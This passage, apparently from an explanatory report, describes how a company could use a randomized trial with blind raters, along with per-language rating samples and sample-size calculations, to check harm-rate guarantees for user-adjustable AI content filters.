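Ratings also go out of date as people reclaim words such as "queer", so the deployer needs to collect enough new ratings in each language from time to time. Under the simple rule above, 99 labelled replies in Hindi can't support a target below 1%, even if none of them is harmful.

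### A trial with real users

All the risk-control experiments above used existing prompts, so nobody in them could respond to a new setting. The DeepMind pilot had real users, but only 27, and it didn't measure harm. To show that a guarantee still holds after users get more control, a company would have to let people use the control and then check what they saw.

The company would first publish its definition of harm, the maximum rate of harm it promises and the limits users can't change. It would then randomly assign users a fixed or adjustable filter, for long enough that people learn what the settings do. Raters who don't know which group a conversation came from would read a random sample from each. The sample has to include conversations with low toxicity scores, because the harm the classifier misses matters most. Paid attackers would separately try every combination of settings.

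The company should decide in advance how large an increase in harmful replies it would accept, and the trial should be able to rule out a larger one. Finding no significant difference between the groups wouldn't be enough, because a small trial can easily miss a large increase. Suppose 1% of conversations contain a harmful reply under the fixed filter, and the company would tolerate an increase of up to half a percentage point. If letting users adjust the filter makes no difference, the trial needs about 4,900 conversations in each group, all from different users, for an 80% chance of ruling out a larger increase with 95% confidence. The adjustable group's rate would also have to be reliably below the promised maximum, overall and in each language or dialect the promise covers.

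A trial of this size can test a promise about insults, but not one about very rare, severe harm. Showing that fewer than one conversation in a million gives real help with a weapon would take about 3 million conversations with no such case. For such harms, a company has better reason to rely on a separate limit that users can't change and on people who attack the system to find failures.
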